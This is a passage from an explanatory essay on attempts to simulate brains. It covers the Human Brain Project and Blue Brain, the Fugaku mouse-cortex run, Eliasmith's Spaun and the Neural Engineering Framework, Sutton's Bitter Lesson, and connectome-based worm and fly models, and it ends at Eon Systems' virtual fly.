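Before the rat model appeared, Markram had won a much larger project and lost control of it. The European Union launched the Human Brain Project in 2013 with a promise of €1 billion. The project eventually received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* (2023). Markram, its founding director, said it would reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of individual cells within a decade. He had made much the same prediction in 2009, so the target date had moved from 2019 to 2023.

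Many neuroscientists considered the goal far-fetched. Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge who was not part of the project, doubted that it would have won funding without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal".

The conflict peaked in 2014, when Markram and the other two members of the executive committee cut much of the research on cognitive neuroscience, which studies how brains produce abilities such as perception and memory. A network of 18 laboratories left, and more than 150 scientists then signed an open letter to the European Commission criticising the project's management and scientific direction. Grant's *Human Brain Project Reviewed* puts the number threatening a boycott at more than 250. Markram attributed the dispute partly to funding and partly to neuroscientists who were "not ready to be united under a single vision".

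The cuts created a scientific problem as well as a political one. Seung had complained in 2009 that neither Blue Brain nor IBM had a clear criterion for success. Cognitive neuroscientists study the abilities a simulated brain would have to reproduce, so the committee had cut the work most likely to provide such a criterion.

An independent mediation committee recommended that the project define its goals more sharply and bring cognitive neuroscience back into the core programme. Grant reports that a Commission review panel also wanted changes in how the project was run. In February 2015 the board of directors voted to replace the three-person executive committee with a larger board, which ended Markram's leadership. More leadership changes followed between 2016 and 2020.

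Under its new leaders, the project produced much useful work, including an atlas of about 200 structures in the human brain. Researchers used the atlas to identify six previously unknown regions in the prefrontal cortex. Another group mapped a part of the hippocampus containing about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. One of the project's most practical results was a set of personalised brain models for people with epilepsy, developed under Viktor Jirsa, a neuroscientist in Marseille. A trial with 356 patients at 11 French hospitals was designed to test whether these models help surgeons locate the origin of seizures. The models combine a patient's brain scans with equations for whole regions rather than individual neurons, which is less detail than Markram had proposed.

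The project ended in September 2023 without simulating a whole human brain. Scientific American quotes Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist and project member, as saying "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, a physicist who left after signing the letter, had expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years of work and did not see one. John Ngai, who directs the American BRAIN Initiative, was more sympathetic, arguing that large projects can reasonably focus on gathering data when the route to a major goal is uncertain.

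The European Commission's expert panel judged the project much more favourably in 2024. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* quotes the panel's conclusion that the project had a "transformative impact" on several fields of research. EBRAINS is the online platform of data, atlases and simulation tools that the project left behind, so it has an interest in publicising this praise, but independent scientists wrote the assessment. They praised the atlases, patient models, brain-inspired computing and the platform itself. Katrin Amunts, the scientific director from 2016, described the project's aim as "a change in the way neuroscience is done".

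Building research infrastructure was one of the project's stated aims from the start, so Amunts did not invent it afterwards to excuse a failure. The project did well by that standard, but it also aimed to simulate the human brain, and that aim probably attracted the money. *A Brain for Europe* (Mahfoud, 2026) examines the tension between building one unified model and accepting that neuroscientists need many. The unified model does not exist, and Mahfoud argues that the project exposed divisions among the European neuroscientists it was meant to unite.

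### How Blue Brain ended

Blue Brain was a separate project with Swiss federal funding. It closed at the end of 2024, a year after the Human Brain Project, with Markram still in charge. By then it aimed to simulate a mouse brain. The project's *Press Resources* give its final totals as 70 million neurons and 88 billion synapses.

Ten years after the TED talk, Orbiter (2019) concluded, "He did not succeed". By contrast, the Blue Brain Project's closing statement, *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished*, describes the mission as overcoming most of the obstacles to semi-automatically building model mouse brains and parts of rat and human brains. The project's models use detailed neurons for most of the mouse brain and simpler ones for less familiar areas. They represent averages and "are not exact digital twins of a specific brain".

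That is a substantial achievement, and other researchers can build on it because the Blue Brain Project published its models, data and more than 18 million lines of code. In 2025 the Open Brain Institute, an independent non-profit foundation, took over providing virtual laboratories where researchers can build and simulate brain tissue. Results from Blue Brain have continued to appear since it closed. For example, *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger model of rat cortex.

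### A whole mouse cortex on Fugaku

In November 2025, researchers in Japan and at the Allen Institute in Seattle presented a detailed simulation of an entire mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. They ran it on the supercomputer Fugaku, which has more than 158,000 nodes. GeekWire reported that each neuron had hundreds of compartments. One second of simulated activity took at most 32 seconds to compute. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the model at the institute, said that much smaller simulations with this level of detail often run thousands of times slower than real time.

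This simulation had about 290 times as many neurons as the rat model published ten years earlier, in 2015. Arkhipov thinks that Fugaku could also hold a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons. The human cortex has about 21 billion, 3.5 times as many, so if he is right, a detailed model of it would need a machine only a few times larger than Fugaku. Such simulations would be very slow, though. If running time grew in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating one minute of macaque brain activity on Fugaku would take about two weeks.

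Simulations still omit mostly the same biology as in 2015. The Fugaku model has no plasticity or neuromodulators, both among the minimum requirements in the 2025 report on brain emulation. It also lacks detailed sensory input, and according to the Allen Institute the simulated cortex was in a resting state. It has about 2,900 synapses per neuron, compared with 8,000 cited by IBM's team for a real mouse.

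Arkhipov said that these improvements would require "much more data than currently available". He added that running a brain model on a supercomputer does not make the model complete or accurate. Markram had presented computing power as the main thing still missing in 2009, but by 2025 computers were nearly large enough and the necessary measurements were still missing.

### Training a model on recordings

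Some researchers now avoid having to model the unmeasured parts by training models on recordings of brain activity instead of assembling them cell by cell. Stanford's Digital Brain Project is one such effort. A team led by Andreas Tolias at Stanford demonstrated the approach in 2025 on the visual cortex of mice. The team recorded thousands of neurons while the mice watched film clips, then trained an artificial neural network to predict the activity. With a small amount of data from a new mouse, the network could also predict that mouse's neural responses, even to kinds of images that were not in the network's training data.

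Blue Brain's researchers had to work out a conductance for every kind of synapse before they could run the model. A trained network learns its parameters from the recordings, so more computation can improve the model as long as there is more to learn from them.

However, the network's parameters need not correspond to anything in the mouse. It is a simulation, not an emulation, so it may be unreliable for predicting the effects of removing a cell type or blocking a channel. It also learns to predict neural activity rather than to behave intelligently. A network trained on mice watching films can predict how the visual cortex will respond to a new film, but it has not learned what a mouse would do next.

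## Spaun, a model of 2.5 million neurons that performs tasks

Chris Eliasmith, a theoretical neuroscientist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, and his team chose what a model should do and then calculated synaptic weights that would make it do that. IBM and Blue Brain, by contrast, built simulated cortex without giving it a task. *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (Eliasmith, 2012), published in *Science*, presented the resulting model, Spaun (Semantic Pointer Architecture Unified Network). Spaun has 2.5 million point neurons. It takes in images of digits and symbols and draws its answers with a simulated arm.

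### Calculating weights instead of learning them

Eliasmith's method is the Neural Engineering Framework (NEF), which he and Charles Anderson set out in a 2003 book. It treats the activity of a group of neurons as a code for a vector (a list of numbers). The supplement to the Science paper, *A large-scale model of the functioning brain*, gives the procedure.

The modeller starts by deciding how the neurons will represent a vector x. Each neuron i gets a preferred direction eᵢ, a gain αᵢ and a constant background current bᵢ, mostly at random. Its activity is then

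aᵢ(x) = Gᵢ[αᵢ(eᵢ · x) + bᵢ]

where Gᵢ is the neuron model that turns current into spikes. The neuron fires fastest when x points in its preferred direction.

To read some function f(x) out of the group, the modeller multiplies each neuron's activity by a decoding weight dᵢ and adds up the results. The best decoding weights are those that minimise the squared error over the range of x:

E = ½ ∫ [f(x) − Σ aᵢ(x)dᵢ]² dx

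This is ordinary least squares, the same calculation that fits a line to a scatter of points, and a computer solves it in one go. The weight of the synapse from neuron i to a neuron j in the next group is then

ωᵢⱼ = αⱼ(eⱼ · dᵢ)

Suppose x is a number between −1 and 1, and the next group should represent x². The first group has four neurons. Neuron 1 is silent when x is negative, and its rate climbs steadily to 100 spikes per second at x = 1. Neuron 2 starts firing only at x = 0.5 but also reaches 100 at x = 1. Neurons 3 and 4 are their mirror images for negative x. Real model neurons respond along a curve, but straight lines simplify the arithmetic. Fitting x² at nine evenly spaced points gives decoding weights of 0.0042 for neuron 1 and 0.0056 for neuron 2, and neurons 3 and 4 get the same weights as the neurons they mirror.

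| x | Neuron 1 (Hz) | Neuron 2 (Hz) | Decoded value | True x² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 75 | 50 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Four neurons give the rough shape of the curve, and more neurons with other thresholds would smooth it. The same spikes can also yield x, with decoding weights of 0.01 for neuron 1, −0.01 for its mirror image and zero for the other two.

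A neuron in the next group that prefers positive values and has a gain of 2 gets synapses from neurons 1 and 2 with weights of 0.0084 and 0.0112. At x = 0.75 its input is 75 × 0.0084 + 50 × 0.0112 = 1.19, which is the decoded value of about 0.60 multiplied by the gain. A neuron that prefers negative values gets the same weights with a minus sign.

Spaun's memory uses groups of neurons that connect back to themselves. If the modeller picks weights that return a group's current value as its next input, the group holds that value for a while after the outside input stops.

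Nengo, free software from Eliasmith's group, does all of this automatically. The example in Nengo's *The NEF algorithm* also computes x², with 50 neurons in one group and 40 in the next. The program generates all 2,000 synaptic weights between them from 50 decoding weights and 40 preferred directions, so the connections in such a network contain much less information than you would expect from their number.

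According to the supplement, this optimisation "replaces learning" and needs several orders of magnitude less computation, but somebody has to specify the function for each connection. Eliasmith's group states in *BioSpaun* (2016) that the NEF explains how neurons might compute something but not what brains compute. Spaun's functions are a separate hypothesis that the team had to supply.

### From an image to a drawn digit

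The list memory task is an example of how Spaun's parts work together. An experimenter shows Spaun the characters "A3", which select the task, then a series of digits, and then a question mark.

Each image has 784 pixels. The vision system passes it through layers of 1,000, 500, 300 and finally 50 units, so that 50 numbers represent the whole image. Eliasmith calls these compressed vectors semantic pointers. Similar images produce similar vectors, and other parts of the model can recover much of the original information from them. The team trained the vision system on natural images and a standard collection of handwritten digits. Only its last layer used spiking neurons, because the other layers would have needed about 250,000 more neurons than the available computers could handle.

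The next step converts the visual vector into a vector for the concept, such as TWO. The team built the order of the numbers into these concept vectors, so Spaun did not have to discover it. They made the vector for TWO by combining ONE with a fixed vector, AddOne, then made THREE by combining TWO with AddOne, and so on.

Working memory then ties each number to its position in the list. For the list 4, 3, 8 the memory is

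P1 ⊗ FOUR + P2 ⊗ THREE + P3 ⊗ EIGHT

where P1, P2 and P3 are vectors for the positions. The symbol ⊗ stands for circular convolution, an operation that blends two vectors into a third of the same length and that can be approximately reversed. Reversing it with P2 gives a noisy copy of THREE. All the items share one vector, so they interfere with each other more as the list grows, and the whole memory fades over several seconds.

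A model of the basal ganglia, a set of structures deep in the brain, selects actions by opening and closing routes between Spaun's other parts. After "A3", it lets incoming digits through to memory. When the question mark appears, it sends the stored items to the motor system. The motor system turns each item into a path for the pen and then into forces at the joints of the arm.

The other tasks reuse the same parts in a different order. Adding the pattern-completion task took only 900 extra neurons, in the basal ganglia and thalamus, whereas a new memory component would take about 200,000.

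### Eight tasks and the human comparison

| Task | Example | Result, and human figure where there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Copy drawing | Redraw a handwritten 4 in the same style | No score |
| Digit recognition | Write the digit in Spaun's own style | 94%; people about 98% |
| Learning from reward | Find the best of three choices as the odds change | Choices followed the odds |
| List memory | Repeat 3 2 4 3 5 | 17 of 22 human averages inside the model's 95% interval |
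| Counting | Start at 3 and count on 2 | 419 ms per step; people 344 ms |
| Question answering | What is fourth in 4 3 8 6? | No human data |
| Rapid variable creation | 0 0 7 4 gives 7 4; what does 0 0 1 4 give? | Answer in 150 ms; people take up to 2 seconds |
| Pattern completion | 1 2 3; 5 6 7; 3 4 ? | 88% after adjustment; people 89% |

The human figure for digit recognition comes from a study of a different handwriting collection, so the four-point gap is only approximate.

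The list-memory comparison is stronger. The 22 human averages cover every position in lists of four, five, six and seven digits. For each list length, Eliasmith's team ran 40 versions of Spaun, each with randomly drawn neurons, much as an experimenter tests 40 different people. Like people, the model remembered the first and last digits best. Science News' *Simulated brain mimics human quirks* quotes Eliasmith on this pattern and on the model's slower counting to higher numbers, saying "That's the kind of thing we couldn't program in". Nobody wrote those curves into the model, but its memory design came from earlier work on human recall, in which the group had fitted two parameters independently, so the match is somewhat less surprising than it might seem from the quotation.

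The pattern-completion score deserves more suspicion. People scored 89% on five problems from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard intelligence test in which they choose among eight answers. Spaun had to produce the answer instead, and it was right in 75% of 40 runs, with a 95% interval from 60% to 88%. To make the scores comparable, the team assumed that in every failed run Spaun would have narrowed the eight options to two and then guessed, which raises its score by 12.5 points to 87.5%. If it had guessed among all eight, the adjusted score would be 78%. The raw result is still impressive for a model that also copies handwriting and remembers lists, but it does not show that Spaun matches people on these problems.

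Markram was as unimpressed by Spaun as he had been by IBM. He told Science News that Spaun leaves out important properties of neurons and is unlikely to reveal anything about the brain's mechanics. "It is not a brain model," he said. His criticism has some merit, since Spaun's neurons fire faster and more regularly than real ones, according to the paper's supplement. In the same Science News article, Christian Machens, a computational neuroscientist in Lisbon, called Spaun a breakthrough because it captures what scientists know about the brain so far. He said it differs from other attempts because it actually does something.

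They disagree partly about the purpose of detail. In *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations*, the philosopher Miłkowski (2015) compares Spaun with Blue Brain and argues that detail improves an explanation only if it affects what is being explained. A modeller therefore has to first specify what the model is meant to explain, because otherwise the model is hard to test. Spaun does well here, since psychologists can compare its errors with a person's. *BioSpaun* is also relevant to Markram's complaint, because it describes a version of Spaun with more complex neurons that still produces behaviour.

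### 640 times fewer neurons than the cat-scale run

IBM's cat-scale cortex simulation had 1.6 billion neurons, 640 times as many as Spaun, and used 6,000 times as much memory. Yet it performed no task, whereas Spaun could recognise a digit, remember it and write it down. For tasks like these, suitable weights matter more than the number of neurons.

Size may still matter. Spaun and the cat-scale model differ in almost everything, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of neuron count. A fairer experiment would run one design at several sizes. According to the supplement, adding or removing neurons changes Spaun's error rates, though the team had not studied this in detail. The team also lacked the computing power to simulate most of the vision system with spiking neurons. Even at 2.5 million neurons, Spaun needed two and a half hours of computing for each simulated second. Its results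 show that a few million neurons are enough for eight narrow tasks when someone has worked out the weights, but not how many a system would need for general ability.

### Four more tasks in six years

According to the 2012 paper, Spaun is "unable to learn completely new tasks", cannot move its eye, and has few concepts beyond the digits 0 to 9. Its synaptic weights change only in the reward task. In that task, one choice was rewarded 72% of the time and the other two 12% each, and the best choice changed every 20 trials. Spaun adjusted to these changes, and the new weights did not disrupt its other tasks. In pattern completion, it works out a new rule but holds it in the activity of its neurons, without changing the weights.

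Eliasmith's team expected the same methods to overcome many of these limits as computing power grew. Popular Science's *Meet Spaun, The Most Complex Simulated Brain Ever* reported a more ambitious plan, in which the experimenters would give Spaun feedback only on whether it was doing well or badly, and Spaun would develop its own strategy for a task.

*Automatic Optimization of the Computation Graph in the Nengo Neural Network Simulator* used an updated Spaun with almost 4 million neurons as a benchmark. Nengo's standard version took 8,926 seconds to simulate one second of the model, while a version for graphics processors took 66 seconds. Although the simulation ran 135 times faster, the model still performed eight tasks.

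Spaun gained new abilities through new design work. *Spaun 2.0* (Choo, 2018), a doctoral thesis from Eliasmith's group, describes a reorganised model with about 6.6 million neurons and 12 tasks. Choo added an arm controller that adapts to unfamiliar forces, a vision system for colour images, and the ability to follow general instructions. The controller does learn, and in a demonstration with a real robot arm it improved within a few reaches after the experimenters attached a weight it had never handled.

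The most interesting addition is instruction following, which lets a user combine old tasks in new ways. In the talk *How to build a brain*, Eliasmith (2023) showed the model working out that a pattern adds two, identifying the digit at a given position in a list, and then adding two to every digit in that list. Eliasmith counts all of this as one task, though the number of possible combinations is large. The designers supplied both the vocabulary of instructions and the operations they call on, so an instruction can rearrange existing operations but cannot create new ones.

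Spaun 2.0 also has about 20 billion connections, which Eliasmith compared with 175 billion for a system like ChatGPT. This comparison makes the two seem more similar than they are, because the NEF generates Spaun's weights from a much smaller set of numbers, whereas training can adjust each of a language model's parameters separately.

### Sutton's case against built-in knowledge

Rich Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning (training by reward), gave a general reason to doubt that hand-built systems can keep up. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation", namely search and learning, "are ultimately the most effective".

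Sutton argues that during a typical research project, the easiest way to improve a system is to build in what people know about the problem, because the available computing power stays about the same. Over a slightly longer period, computing becomes much cheaper, and methods that can use the extra power improve with it, while built-in knowledge improves only when someone adds more. His examples include chess, where programs that searched enormous numbers of positions overtook those based on human understanding of the game, and speech recognition and vision, where learned systems overtook hand-designed ones. He adds that built-in knowledge can eventually hold a system back.

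Spaun's number vectors fit this description well. It took only one formula to build in the order of the digits, and it worked immediately. But the formula does not help with reading a sentence or recognising a face, and a faster computer will not extend it. Sutton's argument is about performance, though, and Eliasmith also wanted to explain how a brain might produce behaviour. A trained network that outscored Spaun on every task would not necessarily explain that better.

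The best reply to Sutton is that successful learning systems also depend on structure that people chose. He himself says that modern vision networks still use convolution, in which the network applies the same small filter at every position in an image. People designed convolution from an idea about images, so the network doesn't have to learn to detect an edge separately in each corner. Language models also depend on an architecture that people chose. *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014) discusses Spaun alongside the Neural Turing Machine, a network whose designers gave it a memory it can read from and write to, then trained it by gradually reducing its errors.

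This reply narrows Sutton's claim more than it refutes it. A sliding filter does not specify what a 2 looks like, and a readable memory does not specify what the network should store there. Training supplies that content, so both can still benefit from more computing power. Spaun's memory and its system for routing information are structures of this general kind, but its designers also filled in number concepts and task rules by hand, and Sutton's objection applies mainly to those.

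Eliasmith's team maintains that a biologically plausible learning rule could learn every part of Spaun. The rule needs an error signal for each part, though, and the team concedes in the supplement that nobody knows how a brain would generate these signals and deliver them to the right places in such a complex structure. The difficulty of learning might also rise steeply as the vectors get longer. Because the team calculated most of the weights instead of having Spaun learn them, Spaun's scores don't show whether its brain-like layout would make learning easier or harder.

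## Worm and fly models built from complete wiring diagrams

Eliasmith's team calculated Spaun's synaptic weights because nobody can measure the weights in a human brain. In two small animals, researchers have at least mapped which neurons connect to which. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and its wiring diagram dates from 1986. For the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, the FlyWire project's map of a female's brain contains 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses.

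Computing power is no obstacle to simulating either animal. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, estimates that a simulated neuron and its synapses need 1 to 100 kilobytes of memory and 1 to 10 million operations per second, so a modern laptop can simulate an insect's brain. If IBM's and Blue Brain's models of cortex did nothing useful mainly because they lacked a real connectome, models of the worm and the fly should behave like the animals, but they do so only in part. The fly's wiring predicts a good deal about how it feeds and grooms itself, but the worm's wiring predicts surprisingly little about how signals spread through its head.

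### What the worm's map leaves out

The original worm map had gaps. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) describes a major one in the ventral cord, a bundle of nerve fibres along the worm's underside. Some earlier attempts to fill this gap assumed, without justification, that a few reconstructed neurons were representative of the rest. By 2025 researchers had mapped the wiring of nine worms, so incomplete anatomy is no longer a good explanation for poor models.

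In the 2010s, the OpenWorm project combined the worm's connectome with models of ion channels and of the worm's body. BAAIWorm, a newer model from researchers in China, added a closed loop for movement, in which the simulated neurons move the body and the body's movement changes what the neurons sense. Schons calls the resulting behaviour "limited and often inaccurate", though he considers both models remarkable given the money spent on them. A real worm also explores, learns to associate smells with experiences, and coordinates with other worms while feeding.

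Electron microscope images show where neurons form synapses, and researchers can count the synapses between two neurons. The images do not directly show how strong a synapse is, how quickly it acts, or its sign (whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron). Modellers often infer the sign from the genes a neuron expresses, but this inference can be wrong. For example, the worm neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with the neurotransmitter glutamate, but in practice it excites AIY because it also releases neuropeptides, small protein-like signalling molecules.

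Neuropeptides cause a second problem for modellers because wiring diagrams don't show the signals they carry. They can drift through the fluid between cells and act on any neuron with the right receptor, even if no synapse connects it to the neuron that released them.

### Stimulating the worm's neurons one at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals spread between neurons. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to one colour of light and glow under another when active. Every 30 seconds, the team activated a single neuron with a tightly focused laser and recorded the other neurons in the head. Data from 113 worms covered 23,433 pairs of head neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs.

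A signal can also reach a neuron indirectly through several others, so synapse counts alone would have been a poor comparison. Randi and colleagues instead built a simulation from the connectome, with connection signs inferred from gene expression and common assumptions about timing. They activated each simulated neuron and calculated how the rest responded.

Pairs of neurons with a large response predicted from the anatomy tended to have a larger measured one. But the model predicted the strength of each response poorly. Its R² was below zero, which means it did worse than predicting the average response for every pair.

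The team then had a program fit the strength and sign of every connection to the measurements, without adding any connections. Agreement improved but was still poor. This suggests that measuring synaptic weights will not be enough to complete the worm model, since even weights chosen to fit the responses could not make the known wiring reproduce them.

Signals outside the synapses explain part of the mismatch. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally, and the mutants' responses matched the anatomy somewhat better than those of normal worms. The clearest example was RID, a neuron with only a few weak outgoing synapses. Judging by the anatomy, three types of neuron should not have responded to RID, but they responded strongly in normal worms and weakly or not at all in the mutants. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that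 appear to communicate entirely outside synapses. The true number is probably higher, because the statistical test was strict.

The experiment has weaknesses, since it held the worms still and used an engineered strain that moves much more slowly than ordinary worms. The simulation's assumptions about timing could also be wrong, but the mismatch is visible without the simulation, because many pairs of neurons with direct synapses showed no detectable signal. The problem may be smaller in mammals, because diffusing molecules take longer to cross a large brain than a worm's head.

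The measured responses also predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did. Later modellers have tested their models against these responses. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) describes a model of a core group of neurons that help control movement. The modellers stimulated each simulated neuron in turn and compared the results with the map from Randi and colleagues. Without any stimulus, the model settled into a state that favours forward movement, a bias that another study also found in the worm's network. Modelling this group is a more modest goal than simulating the whole animal, but the modellers can check the result one neuron at a time.

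### A fly brain with one free parameter

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a much simpler model of a much larger brain. Its 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire point neurons all share the same constants, taken from earlier studies of flies. Each neuron rests at −52 mV and fires at −45 mV.

The strength of each connection is the number of synapses multiplied by 0.275 mV, the model's only free parameter. A program predicts each neuron's neurotransmitter from the microscope images, and that prediction determines the sign of the neuron's outgoing connections.

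These constants determine how many synapses it takes to make a neuron fire. When a spike arrives, each synapse adds 0.275 mV to the receiving neuron's input. The input fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, but the voltage responds with a slower time constant of 20 milliseconds, so it rises by only about 0.043 mV per synapse. The voltage must rise 7 mV to reach the threshold, so a single spike would need to arrive through about 160 synapses at once. If the sending neuron fires 100 times a second, the effects accumulate to an average of 100 × 0.005 × 0.275 ≈ 0.14 mV per synapse, and about 50 synapses are enough.

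No neuron in the model fires without input. In an experiment, the team makes a chosen group of sensory neurons fire and observes which other neurons fire in response. When the sugar-sensing neurons fired 200 times a second, 455 neurons across the brain became active, including MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube) when it tastes something good.

In the largest test, the researchers activated 106 types of neuron in the model and then used light to activate the same types in living flies.

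| | Proboscis moved in real flies | Proboscis did not move |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no movement | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. However, most of these types don't move the proboscis, so predicting "no movement" every time would have been right for 92 of them, or 87%. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% agreed with experiments. Excluding the screen of these 106 types, the figure was 84%, which is a better guide to how well the model works.

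Some individual predictions are more impressive than the totals. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. The model instead predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, but only partly if the sugar was strong enough. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

The model also did well on grooming. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the fly's antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate this neuron, and recordings from flies matched the prediction. Synapse counts alone would suggest that both groups activate it, but in the model the second group also excites three neurons that inhibit it.

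Shiu and colleagues tested whether the wiring mattered by shuffling the connection strengths at random. Sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9 in every run with the real wiring, but in only 1 of 100 runs with shuffled wiring. Size cannot account for the difference, because the shuffled models had the same number of neurons and the same overall set of connection strengths, and needed about as much computing power. But the test doesn't show how accurate a map has to be, because shuffling destroys every kind of structure at once.

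Several of the errors came from things the model leaves out. Because its neurons are silent by default, switching off an inhibitory neuron changes nothing unless something else has made that neuron fire. This probably explains why the model did not predict the effect of a cell type called Phantom, which seems to work by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. The model's prediction for another type, Usnea, was also wrong. Disrupting neuropeptide processing in Usnea neurons had much the same effect as silencing them altogether, which suggests that they rely on neuropeptides, the same kind of signal that is missing from the worm's map.

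The fly and worm models were tested differently, so the fly model's success does not mean that wiring matters more in flies than in worms. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about well-studied routes from the senses to the muscles, and they warn that the model's exact firing rates are unlikely to be right. Randi and colleagues tried to predict the size of the response between almost any two neurons in the worm's head, a much harder test that nobody has yet run on a whole fly brain.

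### What evolution had already worked out

The fly model connects sugar to feeding without any training. In *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that animals are born with much of their behaviour because evolution has shaped the genes that wire their brains. A newly hatched animal that had to learn everything by trial and error would probably starve or be eaten first. In effect, natural selection has already done much of the search that engineers do when they train an artificial network.

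Zador also pointed out that a genome is too small to list every connection in a large brain. The worm's list would fit. It has about 91,000 possible connections from one neuron to another (302 × 302), so recording whether each exists takes 91,000 bits, and its genome holds about 200 million bits. A human brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, and identifying each one's target among 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, so the list would need at least 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The human genome holds about 6 × 10⁹ bits, roughly 600,000 times too few. Human genes must therefore encode compact rules for building a brain, and experience has to supply much of the remaining detail.

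Zador's argument helps explain why a copied fly brain can do something while Blue Brain's rat cortex could not. The fly map records the particular connections that evolution and development produced, including whole pathways from taste to movement. Blue Brain used only average rules for how neurons connect, and it simulated a small piece of cortex with no senses or muscles.

It is less clear how far the argument extends to people. Evolution can build in behaviours like feeding and grooming, but people have to learn to read and do algebra.

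### Fixing the wiring and training the rest

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, found a way to estimate some properties that a wiring diagram does not contain. They modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They used the connectome to set which neurons connected and how many synapses they shared, and inferred from gene expression whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory.

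The unknowns were how quickly each type of neuron responds, its resting voltage, and the strength of one synapse between each pair of types. Because all neurons of a type shared the same values, the network had only 734 free parameters. Without the connectome, the team would have had to estimate well over a million.

The researchers trained these parameters on a task that flies need to perform, estimating how things move across an image. They showed the network film clips and adjusted the parameters to reduce its error. A small second network translated the simulated neurons' activity into an estimate of motion. It received the activity from only a single moment, so only the simulated neurons could compare earlier and later images.

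Lappalainen and colleagues trained the network without recordings from flies, so they could use recordings to test it. They trained 50 versions of the network and compared the best ten with results from 26 earlier studies. Together, these versions correctly predicted whether a neuron responds more to light or to dark for all 32 types where the answer is known. They also identified the T4 and T5 neurons, which biologists already knew were the fly's main motion detectors.

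The team then removed parts of the method to find out what each contributed:

| Version of the model | Light or dark preference | Detection of motion |
|---|---|---|
| Full wiring, trained on the task | Accurate | Accurate |
| Full wiring, random parameters | Accurate | Poor |
| Trained, but knowing only which types connect | Poor | Poor |
| Trained with signs and individual connections, but no synapse counts | Accurate | Finds which neurons detect motion, but not their preferred direction |

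The wiring and the signs of its connections were enough to predict whether a neuron prefers light or dark, but detecting motion also required training. Training could not replace a detailed map either. This is the clearest evidence so far of how wiring and training each contribute, though it comes from one unusually regular circuit and one task.

A model with the right wiring and good performance could still get the biology wrong. The 50 trained versions fell into three groups. T4c, a neuron that detects upward motion in real flies, responded most to upward motion in one group, most to downward motion in another, and had no preferred direction in the third. The groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357. The correct group had the lowest error, but only by a small margin, so someone who looked only at performance could easily have chosen the wrong mechanism.

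A neuron that excites itself through ten synapses shows why this happens. At each step, its activity equals its previous activity multiplied by ten times the strength of one synapse. If the strength is 0.05, the activity halves at every step and soon disappears. If it is 0.1, the activity continues indefinitely, and the neuron can store a memory. The wiring diagram is the same in both cases, but a short recording of the neuron would reveal the strength.

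Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied the same problem in larger networks in 2025. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* summarises the theoretical findings that a fixed wiring diagram often allows many patterns of activity, but that recording a small subset of the neurons can show which one is correct. The neurons influence one another, so a recording of one contains information about the others. In the fly model, knowing which direction T4c prefers was enough to identify the correct behaviour of two other cell types, Mi4 and Mi9.

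Sparse wiring also makes the problem easier. Lappalainen and colleagues created artificial networks that recognised handwritten digits, then tried to reconstruct their activity from the wiring and the task alone. The correlation between the real and reconstructed activity was 0.85 when each neuron connected to 10% of its possible partners, but 0.38 when it connected to 80%. With rough estimates of the connection strengths as well, the correlation exceeded 0.9 at every density.

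These results are encouraging for modellers, because brains are sparsely connected and recording some neurons is much easier than recording all of them. But recordings can only determine the values of parameters the model includes. If neurons also communicate through neuropeptides that the model omits, fitting the model to more data may not help much, as the worm experiment showed.

### Eon's virtual fly

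In early 2026, Eon Systems, a neurotechnology company in San Francisco, released a video of a simulated fly brain controlling a virtual body. The fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that the company announced it had "uploaded" a fly brain. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* describes the approach as fundamentally different from that of projects that relied on machine learning.

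Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more careful. It explains that the team, which included Philip Shiu, combined existing parts. The brain is the model by Shiu and colleagues, with the visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues attached. The body is NeuroMechFly, a physics simulation with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals from the body's senses to the brain and from a few of the brain's output neurons back to the body.

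| Behaviour | What the wiring contributed | What came from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
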